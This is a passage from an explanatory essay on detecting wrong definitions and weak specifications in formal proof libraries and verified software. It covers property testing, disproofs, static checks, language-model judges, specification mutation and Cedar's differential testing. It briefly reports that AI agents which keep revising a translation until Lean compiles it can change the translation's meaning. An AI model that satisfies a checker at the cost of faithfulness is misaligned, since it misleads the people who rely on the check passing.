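Adams read only two definitions. He named the others that a full audit would have to examine, including those of distance, ball and the number of elements in a set. Any of them could matter. For example, if the counting function returned 0 for every set with more than ten members, the theorem would be trivial, but the two definitions Adams read would look the same. He also left out three long hypotheses that other parts of Flyspeck prove, because reviewing them would have been "a mammoth task".

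The audit was not independent, as Adams acknowledged, because he had worked on Flyspeck himself. He is the second author of the project's published account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017).

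## Finding wrong definitions by computer

Adams read only two of the definitions behind the Kepler conjecture. A program can go through thousands, but it has no access to what their authors intended, so it must compare each definition with something else, such as a property it should have, a list of known hazards, a description in English or a running system.

### Searching for a counterexample

One way to find a wrong definition is to state a property it should have and search for values that break it. For example, Isabelle's revised dictionary order should have been transitive. If words are ranked by length, the words "cat" and "dog" and the numbers 1 and 2 are enough to test this. They make four word-number pairs, and there are 64 ways to choose three of these in order, allowing repeats. A program that tries them all soon finds three pairs for which transitivity fails.

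Isabelle's Quickcheck performs such tests with random values. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* explains that Isabelle's Nitpick tool instead translates the property into a simpler logic and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Nitpick can therefore search for a bad order as well as bad pairs, as long as the counterexample is finite. Lean's Plausible library tests a claim on random values and tries to simplify any counterexample it finds. Nitpick's method is harder to adapt to Lean because Lean's types are more complicated, although a tool called Chako now connects Lean to a similar program.

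Random testing works only if the computer can generate suitable values and determine whether the property holds for them. This is easy for pairs of words and numbers, but random testing is no use for Mathlib's manifolds, because no program can determine whether an arbitrary region has unique derivatives.

The method works well for specifications of ordinary programs. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input [42, 1, 500], this specification accepts the output [42, 500], which is missing the 1. It would also accept a program that always returns an empty list. A test can expose the problem by checking whether the specification rejects wrong outputs.

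Such omissions are common. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, Feng and Sergey (2026) report that testing flagged about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in well-known benchmarks for verified programs as too weak.

### Attempting a disproof

A prover can deal with infinite objects that a test cannot. The runaway heater described earlier had a "peak" temperature of 0 because its readings had no upper bound. Lean cannot calculate that supremum by running a program, so random testing would not help. But the library's author could have written down the obvious property that no reading is higher than the peak, and asked a prover to prove or disprove it for every temperature function. The property is easy to disprove because the runaway heater starts at 20 degrees and its peak is 0.

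The kernel checks a disproof as strictly as a proof, so a successful disproof establishes that the formal statement is false. Somebody still has to find out why. The definition may be wrong, the expected property may not hold even for a correct definition, or the source may contain a mistake. Of the 22 targets that Li and colleagues refuted, six were faithful translations of false statements.

A failed attempt to disprove an expected property is weak evidence that the definition is right, because the prover may have missed a disproof. A proof of the property is much stronger evidence.

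A prover can also look for a contradiction in a theorem's hypotheses, which would make the theorem vacuous. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) whose specification was partly vacuous, so a faulty program could pass verification. Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in the contract in January 2022. Again, failing to find a contradiction proves little, but one example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out vacuity.

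### Static checks for known hazards

A static check examines code without running it. For example, the benchmark audit's division checker accepts x/y if y ≠ 0 is a hypothesis, but warns about x/(y − z) unless Lean's automatic tactics can prove that y ≠ z.

Of the audit's 4,833 findings, 1,518 were about division by zero, 796 about subtraction in the natural numbers, 540 about functions such as square roots and logarithms used outside their usual domains, and 538 about division that rounds to a whole number. Language models can remove some of the false alarms. Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly judged 83% of the warnings that the auditors had labelled by hand, at a total cost of nine cents.

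Another useful check looks for variables that a formula introduces and never uses. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this would have helped. By a textbook theorem, a complex function g has a logarithm exactly when g is never 0 and turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without touching 0. An AI system's Lean translation of the second condition began "for every loop" but never mentioned that loop again, and the rest of the condition was always true. With this translation, the theorem became the claim that every function that is never 0 has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with 0 removed.

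Goldweber and colleagues wrote a similar check for program specifications in about 300 lines of code. It gives a strong warning if the specification doesn't constrain the output, or constrains it without referring to the input, as in the sorting example. It gives a milder warning if the specification constrains only part of the output. The check led them to five errors in three verified systems, four through milder warnings that each took less than an hour to investigate. Two of the errors were in Amazon's verified encryption library, where the specification of `Encrypt` allowed a program to return a single zero byte whatever the message was.

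These checks find only hazards that somebody has thought of, and only in the text they examine. The specification "the peak is at most 90" contains no division or unused variable, so a checker would find the heater error only if it examined the definition of "peak" and had a rule that suprema can be placeholders. It also could not detect that a definition of a packing wrongly keeps points 3 apart instead of 2.

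### Language models as judges

A language model can compare Lean code with an English description, which is closer to what a human reviewer does. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works on 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. AI systems translated the statements, without proofs, into Lean. If a translation compiled, two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded its faithfulness from 0 to 10. It was accepted if both gave it at least 9.

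To test the judges, three people independently reviewed Harmonic's Aristotle's translations of 59 of the statements. The automatic verdict matched the human majority in 54 cases. It was more reliable when it accepted a translation (44 of 46 correct) than when it rejected one (10 of 13 correct, including translations that did not compile).

The human reviewers also made mistakes. Any two of them agreed in only 76% to 91% of cases, and checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One disputed translation concerned the fact that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample to the translated statement. The reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2, while Gemini scored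 it 10 and GPT-5.2 scored it 6.

The table shows how many translations compiled, how many of those the judges then rejected, and how many of the rejected ones were really wrong:

| Translator | Compiled | Rejected | Really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 198 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 29 | 3 |

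Human reviewers supplied the last figure for GPT-5.2 with tools. For the others, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections, with access to Lean. This method missed 10 of 57 errors that people had identified. Claude was also partly reviewing its own work. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newer translators.

With tools, GPT-5.2 got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Of the tools, feedback from the Lean compiler made the most difference, but an agent that keeps editing a translation until it compiles can change its meaning. Adding this feedback alone raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but were rejected from 9 to 76.

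Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 source statements as either false in the textbook or missing context lost in extraction. A translator can copy such a statement literally or repair it, and a judge may reject either version. A library definition taken from a faulty source would raise the same problem.

### What happens when errors become rare

By the reviewing models' count, only 4 of the 54 rejections in the table's last two rows were for real errors. In one, Claude's code was supposed to count the different commutative groups with n elements, but Lean compared them all by the usual multiplication modulo n, so the count was always 1, even for n = 4, where it should be 2. Most of the other rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes. It gave different verdicts on nine pairs of translations that Lean proved equivalent.

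This is what one would expect when a fallible judge examines work with few errors. If a fraction e of the translations is wrong, and the judge misses a fraction m of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction f of the right ones, then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

With m and f both 10%, this share is 79% if 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% if 1% are wrong.

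A mature library probably resembles the second case. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of Mathlib's 135,000 definitions are wrong and that a judge has the same 10% error rates. It would flag 1,215 of the 1,350 wrong definitions and 13,365 correct ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false. But at a minute each, a person could check the warnings in 243 hours, compared with 2,250 hours for the whole library. The judge would therefore still be useful, although it would miss 135 wrong definitions.

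Nobody knows the error rates for library definitions, because these studies tested statements that use the library rather than the definitions themselves. The closest measurement comes from the benchmark audit, which scored models separately on several kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both did best at noticing that a statement used the wrong Mathlib concept, with F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.54. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) For general errors in translating hypotheses and conclusions, they scored 0.18 and 0.15. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

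*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to use AI judges on a whole library. In spring 2026, Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious problems. The project said it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any of these without a fatal error.

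### Changing the specification to see whether the proof notices

A proof that a program meets its specification makes a further test possible. Goldweber and colleagues' tool, which works with the verification language Dafny, changes the specification slightly and checks whether the old proof still passes:

1. It makes one small change, such as replacing ≤ with <.
2. It discards the new version if it is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the proof would then tell us nothing new.
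3. It discards the new version if it is vacuous.
4. It runs the whole proof again. If the proof passes, the program does more than the original specification required, and a person decides whether the original was too weak.

Suppose the sorting program always returns an empty list. Its output is in ascending order, even if the specification requires each number to be *strictly* smaller than the next. The proof of this stricter specification passes, which should raise suspicion, because a real sorting program would fail it on [2, 2].

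Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications, including those of six real verified systems. They found ten errors in the real systems, and the developers confirmed all ten. Five came from the static check described above, three from small hand-written proofs about particular inputs and outputs, and two from changing specifications. One of the last two was in the file server daisy-nfsd. Its specification for reading a file's attributes or writing to a file would have let a server return an error every time. Across all 14 specifications, 61 changed versions survived, and 13 of these were false alarms. For the largest systems, the method took up to about three hours on 21 servers.

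The three errors found with hand-written proofs were in QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on an Ethereum network agree even if some are malicious. The specification's model of a malicious computer was too narrow in one respect, because it let the attacker copy honest computers' signatures from only some of the messages it received. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this restriction, the safety proof failed because the model was too permissive in another respect. It let the attacker put honest computers' signatures into a message without having received them. A related function was also underspecified. The original proof had passed because the errors cancelled out.

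*MutDafny* (2025), another tool for Dafny, changes the program instead of the specification. If the proof still passes, the specification was too weak to detect the change. Fonseca and colleagues made such a change by hand when they disabled IronFleet's check for repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. Goldweber and colleagues preferred to change specifications because they are shorter than programs and because a tool can automatically discard versions weaker than the original.

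Neither method reveals a mistake that the program and the specification share. If both use the same wrong formula, changing either one may break the proof, as it would if the formula were right.

### Comparing a model with the real system

If a definition describes something that runs, a computer can run both and compare the results. Amazon uses this method for Cedar, a language in which developers write rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the software that applies the rules. The specification is a Lean model of about 1,700 lines, and the production version is nearly 16,000 lines of Rust. The team proves theorems about the model, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. Every day, the team also runs both versions on millions of random inputs and looks for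 differences.

To create test inputs, Cedar's main generator first produces a description of an application, then data that fit the description, then rules and requests about those data. If it generated rules, users and requests independently, most rules would refer to things that didn't exist, and the tests would mainly trigger error messages. A second generator includes rules with type errors, so that the error handling gets tested too.

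Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, which checks rules for type errors in advance. Testing exposed another 21. Ten of these were found by comparing the Lean and Rust versions, and the other 11 by testing properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule. The team traced one of the differences to a faulty package for reading internet addresses, which they eventually replaced.

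Disselkoen and colleagues could run so many tests because their model is executable. A typical decision took 6 microseconds in Lean and 10 in Rust. Many definitions in Mathlib cannot be run, and a definition of a manifold cannot be checked against a physical one. Random tests also show only that the Lean and Rust versions agree. If both contained the same misunderstanding about permissions, the tests would pass, and the error would come to light only if it conflicted with a property somebody had stated.

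### A limit on faithful translation

All these methods can miss errors. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case, and informally describe the task as "harder than any computational problem".

Bastounis and colleagues start their argument with a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of these, p, the book defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This statement is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then the book's n and r do not exist, and Bastounis and colleagues say that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the statement.

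A careless translator can easily miss this. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no suitable n exists. But Mathlib defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. A translation that uses this definition gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

No program can tell in general whether n exists, for the following reason:

1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether equations have whole-number solutions.
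2. For this polynomial, a suitable n exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. This is harder to decide than the halting problem. Suppose an oracle could say whether the program stops on any given input. If the program stopped on every input, one could go on asking forever without learning that it did.

Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n gives a sequence of problems, each harder than the last. Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of limits needed to reach the answer. The halting problem needs one limit. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, guessing "never stops" until the program stops. The guess is eventually right, but nobody can be sure when. The textbook problem needs two limits, the next version needs three, and so on, so no fixed number is enough for all of them.

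The slogan therefore means "harder than any problem that a fixed number of limits can solve". It applies to a translator that always answers with either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists.

### Does the limit apply to a library?

The theorem is about infinitely many possible texts, whereas a library has a finite number of definitions. It doesn't rule out a program that judges all of Mathlib's 135,000 definitions correctly, because such a program could look up each verdict in a table. Someone would still have to work out the verdicts, but any difficulty in doing so comes from the particular definitions rather than from the theorem.

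A worst-case result may be of little use in judging a given piece of code. The halting problem is an example. No program can decide, for every program, whether it stops, but Disselkoen and colleagues proved that every function in Cedar's Lean model stops, and found a bug in the validator in the process.

Real textbooks also tend to explain more than the one in the argument. An author who defines n as the smallest number with some property normally explains why such a number exists, and a reviewer can ask for the explanation if it is missing. A translator could also return "don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to.

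A faithful translator may also not have to settle the question. It could translate the remark as "there is a smallest such n, and r = 1/(n + 1) satisfies the equation". This makes the textbook's assumption explicit and leaves its truth open, just as *Formal Conjectures* states conjectures whose truth is unknown. Most mathematicians would probably accept the translation, though one could object that the book only assumed that n exists and did not assert it.

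The paper's more practical warning is about systems that keep revising a translation until Lean accepts it. Zhang and colleagues' results with compiler feedback show the same danger in ordinary textbook mathematics, without any undecidable problems. A simple precaution for definitions like the one in the example is to require a proof that the set is not empty before taking its smallest member. No such proof exists for x₁ + x₂ − n, so the bad translation would fail.
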